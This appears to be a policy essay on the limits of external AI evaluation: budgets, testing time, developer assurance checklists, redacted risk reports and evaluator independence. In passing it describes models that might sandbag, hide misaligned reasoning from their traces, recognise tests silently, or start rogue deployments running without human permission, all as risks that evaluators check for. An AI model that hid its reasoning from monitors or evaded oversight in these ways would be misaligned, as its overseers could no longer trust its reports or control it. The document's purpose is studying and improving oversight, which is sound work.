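Few evaluators publish both their spending and all their failed attempts. Epoch AI published both for FrontierMath Erdős, a harmless benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. All were unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, which leaves little doubt about whether an answer is correct.

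In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each made one attempt at each of 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets and different harnesses. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

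| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

These results show why the formula for repeated attempts needs a separate success rate for each task. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or about 7%. If that had been its chance on every problem, it would have solved about 12 of the 61 with three attempts at each. It solved five, two of them on every attempt. The failures are also weak evidence about any single problem, because three failed attempts rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 63%.

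A pricing error also showed how the spending limit affects the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered it at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that attempts stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved problem 1 in this run at a true cost of $405, and they removed that solution from the score because it was over the limit. With a limit of $405, the same run would have counted three solutions instead of two. They also warn that Astra was shown the wrong remaining budget and might otherwise have paced itself differently. OpenAI could have prevented the error by telling Epoch AI the price.

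By 29 October, 17 of the problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released. The solutions may have been produced by other models and with larger budgets, so they do not prove that Astra could have solved the same problems in September. But a score of 3% would have been a poor guide to how long the problems would remain unsolved.

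### Too few hard tasks

A larger computing budget cannot make up for a test that is too easy. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR plots its success rate against the time each task takes a human expert, fits a curve, and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%. This works only if the test includes enough tasks on which the model often fails.

METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks in January, increasing the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more, so when METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that spring, it could say only that the model's time horizon was "at least 16 hours". METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, which is one more reason for caution about its higher estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

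Governments have the same problem. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's set of narrow cyber tests took 12 hours, and the best models already succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks. AISI later estimated a 14-hour horizon. Unless it had added longer tasks by then, that estimate depends on extrapolating beyond the tasks the models attempted.

Long tasks are expensive to prepare because someone has to find out how long they take people. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and uses the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. Three successful attempts at a 16-hour task take 48 hours of skilled work, and failed attempts add more. As a rough guide to the cost of such work, Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*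 records a $70,000 grant for a project that included a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians do on part of FrontierMath.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty increased steadily with length. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether the relationship will hold for tasks that take weeks, because there are too few of them to check.

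*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new set of measurements that METR published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, and more tasks without a clear right answer. One of the added tasks asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, so for now people will still have to write the hard tests.

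### A trial of older models

A test of whether AI helps people do dangerous laboratory work takes longer still, because the participants have to do the work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without AI models. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represent much of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

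In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

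This trial is much better evidence about novices than a multiple-choice test, but it does not prove the models were useless to them. So few people in either group finished the sequence that a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. A 6-point improvement would nearly double the completion rate. A larger trial could narrow the range but would need more laboratory space, supervisors and volunteers with weeks to spare.

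The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the release of GPT-5 and in the same month as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The trial is therefore good evidence about models that their developers had replaced by then. An official could use it to check how much earlier test scores had exaggerated the help novices would get, but not to conclude that a model from late 2026 gives novices little help.

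### Testing before release

Evaluators usually have days or a few weeks to test an unreleased model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists published testing times up to April 2026. An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen spot-checked it against the developers' and evaluators' reports. Many companies do not say how long outsiders had, so the listed times may not be typical.

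| Model and release date | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | 1 week |
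| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations. The longest listed for a 2026 model is eight days.

METR says its standard evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. In theory, the roughly 1,000 runs take about a day, but the software often breaks and METR has to restart runs. Several people also review suspicious successes for cheating. Before the runs start, METR has to learn how the model behaves and adjust the harness on a practice set. A larger computing budget would do little to shorten these steps.

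Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version on 24 January and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Declining was more useful than giving a reassuring report from a hurried test, because readers at least know that Apollo reached no conclusion. METR skips some models, and its results page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a time horizon.

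Long attempts make short testing periods more restrictive. One of Astra's solutions to an Erdős problem took 84 hours. In eight days, a tester could run many such attempts in parallel, but would have time for only about two rounds of finding a fault, fixing it and trying again.

In the longest visit by an external evaluator in 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). It interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing and unreleased models. METR said its understanding of what might slow further progress changed several times during the work, and it was still not confident in its conclusion on that point. If it had had only eight days, it might have published a view that it later changed.

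Charnock and colleagues note that longer tests also create work for developers' employees, who have to supervise them, and can interfere with release dates. Evaluators could save some time by setting up their software and practising on an earlier version of the model, then rerunning the most important tests on the final one. This would not help with tests that nobody has designed yet, which was Apollo's difficulty with Opus 4.6.

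### Who can afford to test

Published figures allow only a rough comparison of evaluators' budgets, because they describe single experiments rather than whole organisations.

| Organisation | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, a developer | A seven-figure computing budget | What OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend on retraining gpt-oss |
| AISI, a state institute | About $10 on average, less than $60 at most | One attempt at a cyber task, with a limit of 50 million tokens |
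| Epoch AI, a non-profit | About $20,000 | One attempt by Astra at each of the 68 Erdős problems |
| Epoch AI, a non-profit | Over $220,000 | All of Astra's attempts at those problems |

At AISI's average price, five attempts at each of 71 cyber tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. State institutes and many universities can easily afford that. AISI expects costs to grow because reliable estimates require many tasks and repeats, and because harder tasks need longer attempts. Repeating Epoch AI's work on Astra would be a serious expense for most university groups. None of these studies includes a computing budget for a university, but university researchers contributed in cheaper ways. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester chose the Erdős problems, and Fithian worked with results that METR had already paid for.

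Developers can reduce the gap by giving evaluators free computing credits. Credits could pay for 50 attempts instead of five, or 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, which would make an inability claim considerably stronger. But they also let the developer decide how thorough the test will be, and an evaluator who relies on them may worry that an unwelcome result will mean fewer credits for the next model.

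Funding for test tasks can create a similar dependence. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI independently developed and owns a later set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, and offers to sell anyone access to the programs that check the answers. So far only OpenAI has bought access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

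Evaluators should still accept credits if the alternative is a test too small to find anything. The developer should commit to the amount before it sees any results, and the evaluator should publish that amount along with the number and length of the attempts the credits paid for. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, so even generous credits would have been of limited use.

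## The developer's documents and assurances

Even with more computing power and time, METR could not have found out for itself whether OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to keep misbehaviour out of its reasoning. That information could come only from OpenAI's staff and records. Outsiders likewise have to learn several other facts behind capability claims from documents, interviews or attestations, which are statements the developer makes and stands behind.

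### Questions that testing cannot answer

Suppose two models produce reasoning traces that never mention cheating in 1,000 test runs. The first model's developer never rewarded or penalised anything in its traces. The second model's developer penalised every mention of cheating, and the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. The traces are good evidence about the first model but not the second, and a tester who sees only the traces cannot tell the two apart.

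A tester also cannot tell from a score whether the developer has obtained a higher one. If METR measures a time horizon of two hours and the developer's engineers have measured six hours with a private harness, repeating METR's test will not reveal the higher result.

The speed of a company's research is even harder to see from outside. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. A model that writes code ten times faster may speed up research only slightly if researchers spend most of their week waiting for experiments to finish.

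People's impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. METR's *Progress Report* recounts its early 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. Such trials have since become harder to run. METR (2026) notes that many programmers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes.

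### The GPT-5 assurance checklist

For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR listed the assumptions behind its interpretation of the results and asked OpenAI to confirm them. OpenAI's system card summarises three of these assumptions, with examples of the answers.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training gave GPT-5 no incentive to hide relevant information or make the evaluation misleading | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant capabilities; no direct training pressure pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
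| GPT-5's ability to sandbag or sabotage research was unlikely to be a large jump over existing models | METR's measurements fit the trend expected from the increase in effective training compute; there was no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | No known evidence directly contradicted the core results; no known elicitation technique or internal tool drastically improved performance |

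METR found no clear sandbagging in the traces, but this would mean much less if OpenAI had trained the model not to write about sandbagging. METR therefore needed the assurance about training pressure in order to interpret the traces.

Effective training compute is the amount of computing a model would have needed if training methods had stayed the same, so it counts better methods as well as more hardware. METR had measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. If OpenAI had used far more effective compute than expected for this modest gain, METR would have had reason to suspect that its tests were missing some of the model's capabilities. OpenAI's answer made it less likely that the tests had missed a large improvement.

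The third assumption was that there was no large elicitation gap, meaning that OpenAI had not found a much better way of running GPT-5 than METR had. METR could treat its score as a reasonable guide to the model's abilities only if this was true.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to significantly mislead researchers about its capabilities or sabotage AI development, or to survive and spread on its own as a "rogue" system. It said these conclusions held with some margin and would probably still hold after a further improvement as large as that from o3 to GPT-5. The conclusion about misleading researchers depended most on the checklist, because a model that could fake its results would also have faked the evidence METR collected. The other conclusions had more independent support, because METR had seen GPT-5 fail at tasks far easier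 than running a research programme.

METR said that OpenAI's background information gave it much higher confidence than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. That seems right, but outsiders can examine only a summary of OpenAI's answers. Lucas Sato of METR said in a LessWrong comment that METR had withheld further details and the specific language of the checklist, and that this did not affect its conclusions. The exact wording matters, though, because a tool that improved performance by a third might not count as "drastic", and "no known evidence" covers only what the people answering knew. Readers of the summary cannot tell how far OpenAI's full answers resolved these uncertainties.

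On 5 November 2025, METR sent OpenAI a longer version of the checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's model for long programming tasks. It received answers to the most critical questions five days later. METR stated that it had not independently verified OpenAI's answers and assumed they were true.

The new version also asked about OpenAI's own use of the model. OpenAI asserted that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. OpenAI also shared confidential information relevant to METR's forecast of how long a task OpenAI's models might manage by April 2026. The forecast allowed for the chance that OpenAI had similarly capable models in use 60 days before their release. Its worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR rounded up to 20 hours. OpenAI's information made METR more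 confident that 20 hours was high enough, but readers cannot check that information.

On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint it was testing, and that METR should ideally rerun the evaluation. An outside tester could easily have mistaken the effects of such a bug for the limits of the model. Much of the value of a developer's information comes from mundane details like this, even when nobody suspects the developer of hiding something.

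A developer's honest answers can still come too late. METR noted that if it had found GPT-5 dangerous in the ways it was checking, the best time to act would have been before it received access, because a company can misuse its own model, or thieves can steal the weights, before release. METR recommended making such assessments before or during training, with a margin for further progress.

### An assurance that changed under questioning

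METR put a similar checklist to Anthropic in 2025, when it reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the questions but not the answers. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

- no training had silently reduced a dangerous capability
- the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible token and the next
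- nobody had seen any checkpoint sandbag, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it
- METR's access was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally

The question about computation between tokens raised an issue that later became a worry with GPT-6 Astra's looped layers. A model that can work things out between tokens doesn't have to write down as much of its reasoning.

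Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible training pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, so it revised parts of its risk report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, since a large company may not know what every part of its training process rewards until someone has to check.

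The correction weakened one of Anthropic's main arguments, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to reason in writing about concealment. Through training, it could get into the habit of leaving misaligned goals out of the trace, or of recognising a test without mentioning it. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, mainly because the model's abilities were so limited, but that argument will not apply to much stronger models.

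METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers in its internal chat and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, who reported nothing substantially inconsistent with the checklist. If one in five relevant employees knew of a discrepancy, interviewing one at random would have a 20% chance of revealing it, and interviewing ten would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute either.

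METR's review improved the document. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor, some of them new. METR also saw both the full and public versions of the document and could comment on what Anthropic had removed. It judged the redactions small and reasonable, and persuaded Anthropic to tell readers more about how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability. METR's access gives readers some protection against a company removing awkward passages, even though they cannot see the missing text.

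### A survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. One section of the report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Tests provided little evidence for this claim, because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff members whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools.

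In May, METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The employee survey's most basic fault was that its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 40% chance would tick the same box as one who saw a 0.1% chance, so even a unanimous result could not establish that the risk was very low.

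Anthropic's handling of the answers added to the problem. It contacted the five people who had initially chosen a higher probability and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of these exchanges. Nobody seems to have asked the people who gave lower probabilities to reconsider, so correcting any errors Anthropic found would tend to lower the estimate.

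The wording may also have influenced respondents. The survey said that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" Anthropic's next safety level for AI research, and a heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work, as it had found in a trial with programmers. Those programmers had overestimated their tools, so the same error could make a model look more capable than it is. But a survey with errors of unknown size in both directions cannot support a confident claim.

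Two of METR's objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. One concerned Anthropic's use of AI research as an early warning for every other field, which assumed that a model would automate AI research before fields such as dangerous biology. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

METR also objected that AI can greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers entirely. Let h be the share of the original working time that people still have to spend, and suppose that AI does the rest almost instantly. Research then goes

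1 / h

times as fast. If AI ran all the experiments and people spent a fifth of the original time on deciding what to try next, the work would go five times as fast. Limited computing power would reduce this in practice, but the conclusion that a model cannot do the whole job does not rule out a large acceleration.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. This should worry anyone who expects such reports to justify a release, because a company deciding whether to release a model does not yet have evidence from months of public use.

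Anthropic gave METR additional information during the review, including analyses of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this pointed to a lower risk, but still needed the outside evidence. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but METR discovered that one of the five employees had never directly answered the key question. METR listed this as a significant fault in Anthropic's work in its original review, then removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the count and add that the improvements were "modest". METR kept its objections to the survey's design and to the argument. It recommended a larger and more neutral survey with an option below 1%, and other measures such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

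### The August report and the speed of research

Anthropic's next risk report appeared in August 2026 and covered February to July. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company again called the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because scores on its best task-based tests had reached their ceiling.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft, and monitoring of everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it reaches that threshold. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

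On 5 November, METR published its review of the August section, along with the results of its 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Those results cast doubt on whether the company was still below the threshold. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated more broadly that the pace for well-specified tasks had about doubled, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

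Access to unreleased models changed the result. Infobae reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who plotted only the public models would have seen a smaller change, or might have taken it for a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its line remains a matter of judgement. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy and thought that the threshold had already been crossed. But the interval around 1.9 extends well below 2 as well as above it, and the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress. METR also attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose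 from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

This simple sum assumes that the causes add rather than multiply, but it shows that the answer may depend on whether the line applies to the whole acceleration or only to AI's part in it. Anthropic's August claim may also have been true when the company made it, since METR's estimate runs to October and includes models that finished training after the August report.

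Outsiders cannot examine the evidence themselves, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements and uncertainty. The 80% figure is particularly hard to assess because readers can see little of the reasoning behind it.

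Some of the remaining evidence was weak. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them, and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. If everyone had really become 12 times as productive, one would expect progress to much more than double, unless computing or something else was limiting the company.

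### A number only Anthropic can calculate

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index and announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation, because it requires records of internal work.

The figure depends on how well the raters recognise work that Claude leads. Suppose they correctly identify a share r of it, and wrongly give Claude the lead in a share f of everything else. If the true share is t, the measured share is

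m = t × r + (1 − t) × f,

which gives

t = (m − f) / (r − f).

If the measurement correctly counts 90% of the work Claude leads and mistakenly counts 10% of the rest, a measured 26% means that Claude leads 20% of the work. If those rates are 60% and 5%, it means 38%. These rates are invented, but outsiders can't measure the real ones. The total also depends on whether one counts projects, working hours or computing, and on whether Claude "leads" a project when a person chose the question and Claude did everything afterwards.

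An evaluator inside the company could check a random sample by hand. With 200 pieces of work and a result near 26%, the estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points, apart from disagreements about the definition. This would take much less work than METR's 11-week study and would make the index much more credible. Until somebody does this, the index is more useful for tracking changes inside Anthropic than for comparing Anthropic with other companies, and it can track those changes only if the raters and the definition stay the same.

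OpenAI has tests with a similar limitation. One of them uses 20 problems that each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. The model has to find the cause of each problem from OpenAI's historical code, logs and experimental data. GPT-5 scored 2%. These problems are more realistic than those in most public benchmarks because they draw on internal material, which OpenAI is unlikely to share.

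### What system cards report

Developers could at least describe their tests well enough for outsiders to judge them. In 2025, researchers proposed STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) for this purpose, starting with chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, developers would explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result influenced their decision.

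GPT-5's system card illustrates why such details matter. An earlier OpenAI system, ChatGPT agent, had failed all 16 attempts at one simulated cyberattack. For the new card, OpenAI ran ChatGPT agent 30 times, and it succeeded once. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, it had about a 58% chance of failing all 16 earlier attempts, so that result was unremarkable. Readers could not have worked this out from a card that reported only "not solved".

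The card also discloses that OpenAI ran its capability tests with GPT-5 set to write at greater length than customers could select. An outsider with only a customer account therefore cannot reproduce the results exactly, and this setting could explain any difference between their scores and OpenAI's.

A fully reported argument can still be unsound. METR rates the information in a risk report separately from the reasoning, and its updated review of the February report found the information sufficient but the reasoning significantly flawed. A better template would not have helped much, since Anthropic had already told METR what the survey asked. The blogger thezvi makes a related criticism of the August edition in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writing that Anthropic essentially concedes some of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged. Readers can make such criticisms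 only when a company publishes its argument along with its scores.

### The developers' case

Asking the developer is often the quickest way to learn about a system, and sometimes the only way, because developers know their systems better than an outsider who studies them for three weeks. OpenAI's engineers could tell METR about the bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because they had built and trained the model, and Anthropic's staff could investigate the pressure on Claude's reasoning because they had the training records. An outsider with the same files might need months to find the relevant ones.

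Publishing some details could also do harm. OpenAI's public summary of its internal report on GPT-5's biological safeguards leaves out information that might help attackers bypass them. In 2025, METR accepted both reasons Anthropic gave for its redactions, the danger of misuse and the need to protect commercially sensitive information.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the much larger redactions of November 2026 in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

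This is a serious argument for withholding research methods from the public. It is a much less convincing reason to withhold, for example, the wording of a staff survey or the error rate of a model that rates research, since neither would help a rival build anything. It also gives no reason to keep the methods from a second evaluator who is bound to secrecy. If two teams saw the same evidence and reached their conclusions separately, the public would have a better basis for trust than with one team, and the evidence could stay private.

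## Who is admitted and what they may publish

A second evaluator can check the first only if the developer gives it access and the contract allows it to publish. In 2023, METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under a nondisclosure agreement. It had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. METR later cited these limits to explain why the work was not the audit some people had taken it for. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the GPT-4 work that the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version.

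### Choosing and paying an evaluator

Developers choose from a small field of evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Evaluators have little room to bargain because they need access that only the developer can give. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

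OpenAI agreed, for example, to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, then received only four. The shortfall is public because SecureBio published a disclosure under AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard includes questions for evaluators about their working conditions and conflicts of interest, and it states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. AEF-1 is voluntary, so it couldn't make OpenAI wait.

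METR does not take payment from AI companies or their employees. CNBC reports that donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR therefore depends on developers more for access to models than for money. It has disclosed that working with unreleased models, and using computing power it does not fully pay for, give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It has also disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of those companies.

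Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with those they examine. Both are right. METR's ties make it a poor substitute for a regulator, but they don't make its measurements wrong, and an evaluator with no connections might not know what to look for.

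### A right to block and a right to leave

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR thinks it reasonable for a developer to check a report for trade secrets, and it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for those. METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review, and it was free to publish anything based only on public information. But it told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

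METR concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it. If those scores were confidential and had supported the opposite conclusion, OpenAI could have kept that conclusion from the public. An informal understanding offers little protection against this, because a company has the most reason to use its legal rights when the finding is bad.

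Terms vary even for similar work. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and that METR approved the final text.

METR negotiated more freedom for a broader exercise early in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make them hard to stop.

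METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments. A company could also withdraw without an announcement any time before it approved its non-public information for publication. Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this explicitly only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

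METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how the need for good relations with the companies affected the work. Partly for this reason, METR offered the silent exit and chose to object to a redaction only if it had a fairly strong reason. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

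Leaving out claims that one cannot solidly defend is good practice, but METR had a reason to be stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. A bigger problem is that readers can't tell whether a fifth company, beyond the four in the report, took part, read its private report and left.

### How true reports can mislead

When companies decide which evaluation reports can be published, the public record can be misleading even if every published report is accurate. Suppose outsiders carry out 100 evaluations and find a serious problem in 30. Companies allow publication of 63 of the 70 reassuring reports and 10 of the 30 that found a serious problem. About 14% of the 73 published reports then describe a serious problem, compared with 30% of all the evaluations.

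More generally, let π be the true share of evaluations that find a problem, b the share of those that get published, and g the share of reassuring evaluations that get published. The share of published reports that describe a problem is then

πb / (πb + (1 − π)g).

This equals π only if b = g. Having more evaluations does not help, since the same filter applies to all of them.

Readers could correct for some of this if they knew which evaluations had taken place. In the example, 20 of the 27 unpublished reports (74%) found a serious problem, so someone who knew that an evaluation had ended without a published report would have good reason to worry. A silent exit prevents that inference because nobody outside knows there was anything to publish.

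Selective citation can also make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose four outside teams test a model that scores 50 on average, and their results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the four results will be about 45 on average. A developer that cites only this result would understate the model's score by about five points, even though the team ran the test honestly and reported it correctly. If the capability threshold were 48, the model would seem to be safely below it. A developer can create a similar bias before any test begins by choosing teams that tend to interpret ambiguous results leniently.

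Omissions from a report are easier to notice when there is a visible sign of them. When a reader asked what METR had withheld from its GPT-5 report, Sato could list it, including some longer extracts from reasoning traces. METR (2026) also saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed how much Anthropic had removed and whether its public reasons were sound. There is no such sign when a company never puts the evidence in its report. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR notes that it did not review whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate.

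### The promise to embed evaluators

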